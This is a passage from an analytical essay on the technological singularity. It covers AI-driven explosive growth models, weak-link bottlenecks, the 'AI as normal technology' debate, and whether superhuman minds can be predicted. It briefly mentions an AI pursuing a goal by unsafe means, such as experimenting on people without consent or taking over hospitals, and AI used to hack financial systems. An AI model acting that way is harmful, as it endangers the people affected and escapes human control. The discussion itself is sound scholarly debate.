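| 95% | 6 months | 20 times |
| 99% | about 5 weeks | 100 times |

If a tenfold speed-up applied to technology as a whole, a century of progress would take ten years. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year, which multiplies it by about seven in a century. To grow sevenfold in a decade, it would have to rise by about 22 percent a year.

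If AI made the nine years of thinking a thousand times faster, they would take just over three days and the whole project a year and three days. A later AI that thought a thousand times faster still could save at most those three days. The first large speedup would bring nearly all of the benefit, so this would still not be a runaway, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner.

That conclusion holds only if the trial still takes a year. A better researcher might replace most of it with a simulation, or find a treatment whose effects show up sooner. If the trial shrank to a month, the whole project would go 120 times faster than it originally did. More's argument therefore depends on there being slow steps that superhuman minds cannot get around, and Vinge replied to Benford that there may be fewer of these than people think.

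### Full automation

Economists have asked the same question about whole economies. In their models, output depends on technology, labour and capital (machines, buildings and computers). An economy can use its output to build more machines, but since birth rates fell, greater output has not brought more workers. If machines could do everything that workers do, the number of workers would no longer limit output.

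Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In the first, growth rates rise without limit but are finite on any given date. This happens if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving. Output is then A·K, where A is the level of technology and K is the amount of capital, and

growth rate of output = g + s·A − δ

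Here g is the rate at which technology improves, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. As A rises exponentially, so does the growth rate, much as in Kurzweil's double exponential.

In the second kind of explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen if machines do all the research:

dA/dt = K · A^φ

More capital produces more ideas, and better technology produces more capital. If φ is above zero, meaning that existing technology makes new discoveries easier, capital and technology together grow faster than exponentially and reach infinity, but not if φ is zero or negative. Aghion and colleagues note that ideas seem to be getting harder to find, which is evidence against a high φ.

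But growth can explode even when ideas get harder to find, if machines produce the goods as well as the ideas. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider the case where capital includes AI workers. Doubling capital then raises output directly and also funds more research, which raises output further. Growth accelerates if the two effects together more than double output. Using the estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that the direct effect only needs to multiply output by about 1.6 for this to happen.

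Their second argument does not depend on new ideas. They calculate that an AI equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by more than 30 percent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, growth that fast becomes unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

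Economic growth is usually called "explosive" when it reaches 30 percent a year, which is about ten times the recent world rate and would double output in less than three years. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that AI could restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. More output would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so raise output again. He judges explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu think it about as likely as not that widespread automation will happen this century and lead to explosive growth.

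The experts in a survey that Davidson discusses were far more conservative. Each of them thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, until 2100. But the survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and didn't mention advanced AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do every job.

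### The tasks that stay slow

All of these explosions happen only if machines can take over every task the economy cannot do without, or if the economy can manage with very little of the tasks they can't take over. Charles Jones, who co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the study of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues, has become the best-known defender of the view that this will take a long time. He calls the remaining tasks "weak links". His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else worked.

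The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If the elasticity is 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for the ten-year project, so making 95 percent of the economy infinitely productive multiplies output by 20. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the same change multiplies output by only 3.6. At 0.75 it multiplies output by 8,000, and at 1, a single infinitely productive task would make output infinite.

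Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. At an elasticity of substitution of one half, an unlimited supply of free software would therefore make the country only about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in half of all paid labour, their rough figure for everything a person could do remotely at a computer. That is close to what many recent definitions of AGI require. At an elasticity of 0.3, this would raise output by less than a fifth.

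These results seem very small partly because they assume nothing else in the economy adjusts, but people who used to work at computers would look for other jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu include this effect in a calculation where AI does 90 percent of tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity is one half. Output rises 100-fold instead of 10-fold, because all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks move to the remaining tenth. This is too optimistic, because it would require accountants to become good nurses and electricians, and AI to be practically free. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware of 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

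A hundredfold rise would count as explosive growth if it took less than about 17 years. Afterward, growth would fall back to the pace at which people improved at the remaining tasks. More's word "surge" fits this case, although he almost certainly meant something smaller.

Physical laws may produce weak links that no amount of intelligence can remove. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem limits how much of the heat in a power plant can become useful work. A superintelligent engineer might find other sources of energy, so such limits are a stronger reason to doubt infinite output than to doubt a very large rise.

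### How slowly an explosion could begin

Jones and Tonetti also used the history of automation to simulate the future. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, 87 percent of American productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. In the simulation, automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates.

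In the first version, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been without the acceleration. After that, the outcome depends on whether people always have to do a few essential tasks. If they do, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year. If machines can take over every task, growth explodes. The two paths look almost the same for the first 75 years, so no one could tell from economic data in those years which path the world was on.

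In the second version, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In a slightly later version, which Jones presented in the Stanford talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects at least 30 percent by 2040, because it assumes automation will come sooner than Jones does.

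That disagreement is mostly about the model's assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links, but growth in Jones's model explodes once the last weak link is gone. Someone who expects machines to be able to do every job by 2035 could accept the model's equations and still reject its forecast.

The historical estimates are also less reliable than the precise forecasts suggest. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If tasks became automated half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The elasticity is uncertain too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United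 States, and the formula gives very different results at the two ends of that range. All such estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, which are poor evidence about an economy where most work costs almost nothing.

### Normal technology or a century in a decade

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) updated More's side of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects will spread as the effects of earlier tools did, and they reject the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

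*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention from the making of useful products and from the spread of those products. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. People first use such products for simple purposes and only later adapt their work and habits to them. Each stage has its own delays, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in how people live.

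Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Inventors had electric motors in the 1880s, but according to a summary of their work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. Owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to AGI in a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, stating in its subtitle that no threshold of capability "will lead to sudden impacts". If that is right, building an AGI would not in itself bring about any kind of singularity.

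The electric motor is an imperfect comparison because, unlike a motor, an AI as capable as a good engineer could redesign the factory around it. A sufficiently general AI might not even require a redesign, since a company could give it a remote employee's work and change nothing else. But people would still have to decide to trust it, pay for it and let it act, and regulators would have to approve some of its uses. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it is not evidence against the essay's argument.

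Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects much faster change. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He did not expect an overnight transformation. He listed many of the obstacles More had raised, including slow experiments and human institutions, but thought very capable AI would find ways around some of them. For instance, clinical trials take a long time partly because many drugs work only slightly, and a drug with an obvious effect would need a shorter trial.

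Amodei forecasts a tenfold speed-up, so AI would have to remove 90 percent of the time that medical progress now takes, including the time spent on trials, approvals and manufacturing as well as thought. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that AI could bring about a century of progress in technology generally within a decade. Its reasoning is that the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human researchers has, fast enough to speed up research even as ideas got harder to find.

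Both sides accept that some steps are slow, but they disagree about how much of the whole process those steps make up. Neither side has a good measurement, because the answer depends on what future machines will be able to do. Amodei's prediction is also narrow, since ten years of very rapid medical progress would change billions of lives without speeding up the building of houses and railways or the deciding of court cases.

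Governments could also slow the change, for instance by requiring human supervision of AI in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that this would hold back growth for long. England once banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery to keep other countries from using its industrial technology. People smuggled out both, along with blueprints, from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament finally repealed the bans. But England used the technology freely itself, so the case is weak evidence about whether a country can restrict AI at home.

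### What has happened so far

Software is the natural place to look for early effects, since AI already writes a great deal of code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

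The gap is about what one would expect if coding were one step among several. Suppose a release takes a fixed series of steps and coding now goes 2.8 times as fast. Releases would rise by 30 percent if coding previously took about 36 percent of the time. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent over the original rate. The calculation is rough because the 180 percent increase in coding activity is the highest figure in the study, and more activity does not always mean more useful code. Companies may also get more out of the same tools by reorganising the other steps, as factories eventually did for electricity.

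Vinge said that one sign of the approaching Singularity would be persistent unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries. Radiology is a well-known test case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but Jones reports that there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so automating it can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

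American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and Jones reported no departure from that trend in a May 2026 talk. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person at it is not 100 million times more productive. Computers have become so cheap that they still account for only a few percent of national income.

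This is good evidence that the AI of 2026 has not transformed the economy, but weak evidence about AGI. Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation shows almost no acceleration for decades, even in the version where growth eventually explodes. Their faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, which has not happened. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.7. Even the higher figure would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good decade.

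Damage could come much sooner than growth. Speeding up an economy requires progress on nearly all of its weak links, but breaking one link can be enough to cause a disaster. Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman only at software, which someone could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. More expects gradual change mostly because building things and winning people's cooperation take time, but an attacker may need to do neither.

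## Whether a world with superhuman intelligence can be predicted

Economists who model a fully automated economy assume that people can predict, at least roughly, what it would do. In his boldest statements, Vinge denied this. Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, quotes him as saying he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Vinge's favourite comparison for people faced with smarter minds was a goldfish. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish "could not understand what we are doing here this afternoon". This comparison and the "opaque wall across the future" that he described in 1993 express the strong form of his claim, that people cannot forecast anything beyond the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

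The mild form, which he settled for in 1998, is that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than it used to be. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, similarly called what comes after the Singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. Only the strong form would set the Singularity sharply apart from everything before it, because new technology has often made the world harder to understand, and a human-level AGI could do the same.

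The idea came from a problem with writing fiction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of it. After his early story "Bookworm, Run!", he tried to write something like a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell had a point, because a novelist has to work out what a character says and does on every page. A forecaster can often manage with much less detail, and most objections to Vinge start from that difference.

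### The objections of 1998

At the 1998 symposium, Bostrom objected to Unpredictability, one of the three claims he had distinguished. He pointed out that it is a claim about both what people know now and what they could ever know. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could tell whether a given action would help or do harm.

That is a reason to hope the claim is false, but it isn't evidence that it is. Bostrom's examples of what he thought people could predict are a stronger objection. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economics to explain some of their behaviour. He also thought the makers of a superintelligence could choose its values, and that it would be powerful enough to make the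 world fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds the first one, and work out what world each set of values would lead to. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because history would run along one of a few tracks to its end.

The track hypothesis depends on the makers getting the values right. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake. That was easier to believe in 1998, when people still expected to write an AI's goals into its program. The developers of today's leading systems train them instead, and cannot determine a system's goals by inspecting its weights, so a mistake would be easier to make and harder to notice.

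Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison, arguing that goldfish don't understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans have language and logic, which can express an enormous range of ideas, including ideas about minds quite unlike their own. He added that even a very stupid computer can handle almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail, and that groups of people manage things no single member understands, so humanity isn't bound by the limits of one person. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall.

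In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a mailing list message, Hanson proposed using what people know about humans, animals and computers to imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and work out which kinds somebody would want to build. He mentioned older researchers' complaint that each new generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. This might mean that people have already found most of the important concepts or, if Vinge was right, that human minds can form only these concepts and keep coming back to them. The complaint therefore gives little support to either view.

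A bigger problem for Hanson is that people may not have time to understand everything they could understand in principle. Someone who read 50 pages a day would need nearly 14 years to read the first written versions of the Riemann proof, and by then a fast machine might have produced thousands more proofs. Still, mathematicians knew exactly what Claude had proved and that the proof was valid, so they understood far more than a goldfish would.

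Hal Finney defended a middle position, that people might predict simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He gave the example of a butterfly, which has no idea what a human is but keeps away from people because, in its crude model of the world, large animals are dangerous. Finney's conclusion is right, but simple predictions would not necessarily protect anybody. A butterfly's model doesn't include pesticides or motorways, which can also kill it.

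The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that people can predict something whenever they have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. For example, nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but it was reasonable to think that Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole. To show that the future after superhuman AI is unpredictable in this sense, Vinge would have to show that people should consider every possible future equally likely, an idea Nielsen thought ridiculous.

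Nielsen also argued that physics and mathematics rule out many futures, whoever is in charge. Under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible for a superintelligence too. In 1982, physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So people can discover limits on future technology without inventing it, and sometimes without learning any new physics.

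These limits are real but not very informative. A government can't predict what the economy will look like from the fact that nobody will ever send a message faster than light. Nielsen wasn't sure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, and added that people are bad at forecasting those even without superhuman AI.

He also doubted whether superhuman machines would take over everything people care about. Humans and bacteria can both be called dominant on Earth because they mostly need different things. If superhuman machines pursued things that people have no use for, much of human life might remain as predictable as before.

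### How far Vinge gave way

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson. He also conceded that, over the previous five or ten years, he had found a "more level-headed view of superhumanity" increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because the rest of the mind would be sorting through vast amounts of information below the level of awareness. Vinge found such a creature "fairly imaginable", since people also depend on unconscious mental processes.

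He also said that if the transition is slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death". That makes sense only if people can correctly predict something about superhumans.

Hanson replied that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He thought their remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that if humanity's descendants keep improving their technology for a billion years, their world will be very hard for us to imagine. Vinge was suggesting that a change of that size could happen within a few years. On this reading, a world with superhuman intelligence is no harder to predict than the very distant future has always been.

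Vinge never entirely gave up the strong form. In the 2008 interview, he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. But his only argument there was the goldfish comparison, which Hanson had already given a good reason to doubt.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky described more exactly what people can't predict about a smarter mind. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers were not that good at chess, so they could not have predicted its moves without a computer's help. But they knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would succeed. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As a player gets better, an observer becomes less sure of its next move but more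 sure of how the game will end.

Someone can predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose an observer gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the observer has no idea which is best, each gets 5 percent. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly.

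A surprising move also has a different explanation in each game. Deep Blue plays a move only if it calculates that every other move is worse, so an unexpected move from it probably rests on something the observer missed. An unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably just a blunder. The observer therefore knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead to a win, a fact that a list of probabilities for its next move leaves out.

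Yudkowsky had made a similar point about people in *Belief in Intelligence*. He was too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, and would have guessed the same move for either in any position. But because he believed Kasparov was the better player, he could still predict that Kasparov would win.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies this to the whole world. The smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, but the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

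Chess is a less reliable guide to the world than it looks. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows some of the difficulties using the record of AlphaZero, a later chess program. AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against the program Stockfish, so even a player far better than any human does not always win. Both sides also started those games with the same pieces. The post puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. At that rate, a grandmaster rated 2,500 would have an even chance against it with a head start worth about five pawns. People would start with nearly all the world's money, factories and legal authority, which may be worth much more than five pawns or may count for less than it seems.

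AlphaZero is also evidence against the goldfish comparison. According to the same post, experts could explain why most of its moves were among the best candidates, and the few moves that baffled them often made sense after they had played through some continuations. This is understanding after the event rather than prediction, but a goldfish can't manage even that. However, chess is a small domain with fixed rules, whereas a superintelligence could use facts about chemistry or human psychology that nobody has discovered yet.

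### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the loss is more serious. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) offers a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

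The proof works only if predicting means working out the decisions in one's own mind. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted any of its moves by running a second copy of the program, without becoming better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes this condition explicit with the words "without machine aid".

The conclusion is also weaker than the word "unpredictability" suggests, because it rules out predicting every decision but not predicting most of them. For example, people can predict that a superintelligence trying to be helpful would answer 56 if asked for seven times eight. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the game. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than random guessing and can predict some outcomes. The proof also doesn't require the smarter mind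 to be a machine or superhuman. The same reasoning shows that an average club player can't predict all of Kasparov's moves, so this kind of unpredictability is not enough to end the human era.

His more worrying argument is about side effects. Vingean uncertainty allows confidence about the result an AI will achieve but very little about its method, and he writes that there are countless ways to reach almost any goal, most of them unsafe. This hardly matters in chess, where lost pieces are of no concern once the game is over. But someone who correctly predicts that an AI will cure a disease still doesn't know whether it will do so with a new drug, by experimenting on people without their consent, or by taking over the hospitals. For the people affected, the method may matter as much as the result.

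Yampolskiy concludes that people can never make AI completely safe but can make it safer, because they can predict something about the systems they design. Bridges and medicines aren't completely safe either, so the practical question is how much people can predict, which the proof doesn't establish.

### Goals and experiences

The chess examples all assume that the observer knows what the player wants. Being sure that an AI will reach its goal doesn't help much with prediction if nobody knows the goal. A forecaster can still make some predictions, because many different goals require the same means. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine whose purpose nobody can guess. People could recognise the metal pipes as a way to hold a shape and the superconducting cables as a way to move electricity, and conclude that the builders needed energy for something. Similarly, a forecaster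 might be more confident that a superintelligence would want energy and computing power than about what it would use them for.

Probably nobody can imagine what it would be like to be a superhuman mind, but we may still be able to predict some of what it does. Biologists can predict when bats will leave a cave without being able to imagine what it is like to be a bat. Vinge told Kelly that if a person's mind grew a million or a billion times bigger, the result would resemble that person about as much as a person resembles a zygote, the single cell each of us grew from. Bostrom conceded to Vinge that what it is like to be a superhuman mind might be as incomprehensible to us as what it is like to be human is to goldfish.

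A machine of roughly human ability would raise some of these difficulties and not others.

| What someone wants to predict | If the AI is far beyond human ability | If the AI is at about human level |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact actions | Usually impossible without machine help | Often hard, because it may think in unfamiliar ways |
| Whether it gets what it wants | Likely, if it starts with enough resources | Very uncertain where people oppose it |
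| What it wants | Depends on how well its makers trained and tested it | Depends on the same thing |
| What its experience is like, if it has any | Perhaps beyond human imagination | Perhaps nothing like a human's, even if its abilities are |

The difficulty with goals already applies fully to AGI, because developers would train a human-level system by much the same methods as a superhuman one. Arbital notes that even an AI less capable than people overall can surprise them, because it may find solutions where people have trouble looking.

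The second row of the table implies that the result of a game is most uncertain when the players are equal, and becomes more predictable as one pulls ahead. If the same holds outside chess, it would be hardest to forecast who will prevail when machines are roughly as capable as people, which is the period after AGI and before the Singularity. Vinge's wall would then be in the wrong place for this question, since the result would become easier to predict, though not necessarily better, once the machines were far ahead.

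### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Part of what Vinge found unknowable has nothing to do with AI. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. If someone could state today exactly what a scientist will discover tomorrow, that person would already have discovered it. Popper also argued that no scientific predictor, whether a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

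Popper's argument resembles Yampolskiy's proof, because in both cases a perfect prediction would give the predictor what it was supposed to lack. But Popper's argument doesn't require anyone to be smarter than anyone else. No physicist in 1890 could have predicted the content of quantum mechanics, because that would have meant discovering it, and a superintelligence couldn't predict the content of its own later discoveries either. On Popper's view, then, people have always faced a limit on what they can predict, and superhuman minds would face one too.

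Popper thought some social prediction was possible. He allowed, for example, that economists can say what will happen if certain conditions hold. People can also predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. Mathematicians can sensibly discuss when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, although none of them can write out the proof.

A human-level AGI would make Popper's problem worse without changing its nature. If machines did research ten times as fast as people do now, a five-year forecast would have to allow for as many unknown discoveries as a fifty-year forecast does today, and fifty-year forecasts are usually poor. Progress over any given period would become harder to predict, even if humans could have made and understood every discovery. That comes close to Vinge's mild claim, but it requires no superhuman mind, or at most a weakly superhuman one. So anyone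 who defines the Singularity by the mild claim alone will find it hard to explain why AGI would not be enough.

### Whose horizon it is

Defining the Singularity by what people can predict also means that whether it happens depends on who is predicting and when. Bostrom pointed this out in a September 1997 mailing list message, replying to someone who used the word for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. If Bostrom found a way to make one meaningful forecast about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if computing power exploded and everything else looked like a singularity. He suggested calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosive change.

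The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had raised a similar objection in 1982, at the conference where Vinge first used the term. Vinge told Orban that Moravec agreed with everything he said except the word. Moravec thought the transition would be smooth for those taking part. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, and he expected to understand what was going on. Vinge accepted that if people became smarter along the way, his claims about unintelligibility might be "a moot point".

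The horizon can also vary between people living at the same time. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator at the symposium, thought that the future had already become too confusing for most people to predict, so their singularity had arrived. But one person's failure to see past a certain point is weak evidence that nobody can. When someone claimed that nobody could assign probabilities to what a superintelligence would do, Hanson replied that most people can't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole, but that doesn't stop others from doing it.

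A prediction horizon also moves with the observer. Someone in 1993 may have been unable to see past 2026, but people in 2026 can make reasonable guesses about 2027. If the Singularity were only a horizon, nobody would ever reach it. Vinge avoids this problem by tying the Singularity to the creation of superhuman minds, which either exist or don't. Likewise, once people agree on a standard for AGI, a machine either meets it or doesn't, however well anyone predicted it. A horizon depends partly on the forecaster, so it can't be the same thing as AGI.

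### How well people foresaw AI

Forecasters have often been badly wrong about AI, usually by underestimating its progress. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2025 the institute compared their answers with what had happened. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the AI experts at 8.6 percent.

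The superforecasters and experts also underestimated AI progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters gave probabilities of 7 to 20 percent to the results AI systems achieved, and the experts gave 21 to 44 percent.

In 2026, the Riemann proof came far sooner than human forecasters or Claude itself had expected. Both had to judge only whether and when a proof would come, not what it would contain, so Popper's argument didn't make their mistake inevitable. But Claude's error suggests that AI systems may have as much trouble as people in foreseeing what AI can do.

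Some of those who expected fast progress did better. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is not Amodei's essay of the same title, notes that Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2010, Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent, though some independent estimates are much lower. The gap shows how much these figures depend on who decides whether a vague prediction has come true.

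Overall trends have been easier to forecast than particular achievements. On Epoch AI's index, the jump to a new record in November 2026 equaled only about four months of progress at the earlier rate, so someone who had extended the trend line would have been wrong by only months. But the trend line gave no indication of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would still have surprised someone who knew the index score in advance.

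These misses are poor evidence that the wall is getting close, though they are sometimes taken as a sign of it. The forecasters in the tournament were predicting the work of human researchers with ordinary tools, not that of a superhuman mind. They made the familiar mistake of underestimating how long a fast trend will continue. An event with a probability of 2.3 percent should also happen about once in 43 tries, so a single miss proves little, though several misses in the same direction suggest a bias.

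Forecasters can correct a bias once they know about it. The experts also did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, which suggests that knowing the subject helped. AI progress was predictable throughout by Nielsen's standard, though most people predicted it badly. Vinge's strong claim would need evidence that the best-informed forecasters did no better than chance and didn't improve however much they learned.

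## Cases with AGI but no singularity, and the reverse

People associate the singularity with AGI, superhuman intelligence, very fast progress and an unpredictable future, but these need not occur together. Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as essential and speed as a side effect. He also expected progress to become harder for people to understand. The table applies his standard to nine imaginary cases and to the world of December 2026.

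| Case | AGI | Superhuman intelligence | Very fast progress | Unpredictability | Vinge's Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One costly machine that thinks at human speed | Yes | No | No | About the same as today | No |
| Cheap AI that never exceeds human quality | Yes | Weak at most, through speed | Likely for a time | Moderate | Only in a weak sense, if at all |
| AI that the law holds at human level | Yes | No | Possible | Moderate | No, while the law holds |
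| AI that the law holds somewhat above people | Yes | Yes | Possible | Moderate | Yes, probably a slow one |
| Enhanced humans | No | Yes | Perhaps not at first | High for everyone else | Yes |
| A human-machine network that exceeds any person | Not required | Yes | Likely | High | Yes |
| Uploaded minds that run very fast | Depends on the definition | Weak | Likely | Moderate | Only in a weak sense |
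| Nanotechnology alone | No | No | Yes, for a time | Moderate | No |
| Superhuman AI with a known goal | Yes | Yes | Likely | Low for the result, high for the method | Yes |
| The world in December 2026 | Depends on the definition | In mathematics, but not generally | In a few fields | High in a few fields | Not yet |

### AGI without a Singularity

Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that is as capable as a good engineer in every respect, but thinks at human speed and costs $10 million a year to run. It would meet any definition of AGI that requires only human-level ability. A company could hire 50 engineers at $200,000 each for the same money, so hardly anyone would use the machine. If its running cost halved every year, it would still cost more than one engineer for over five and a half years. During that time, AGI would exist but have little effect outside AI research.

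Cheap AI that stalled at human level would change much more, because companies could run so many copies. In an October 2026 lecture, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the world has only about ten million researchers but might one day have a billion virtual scientists, according to 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). That would be a hundred for every human researcher, though some would duplicate one another's work. If Davidson and Houlden's penalty for duplication also held at this scale, the virtual scientists would get about 17 times as much done as today's researchers, provided nothing else held them up. Nobody could keep up with all their results, though people could follow any one of them.

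Vinge wrote in 1998 that one symptom of a developing Singularity would be the end of crippling shortages of scientists and engineers at the most effective research organisations. A billion virtual scientists would end those shortages even if none was cleverer than a human. The symptom could therefore appear without the strongly superhuman minds Vinge envisioned.

Such a stall might also end through better coordination between AIs, which could make a group of them superhuman even if each member stayed at human level. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, lists coordination as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models and more data, new technical approaches, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Bostrom's reasons for not counting companies as superintelligences might not apply to a group of AIs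 with a shared memory, since any member could speak for the group and draw on everything the group knew.

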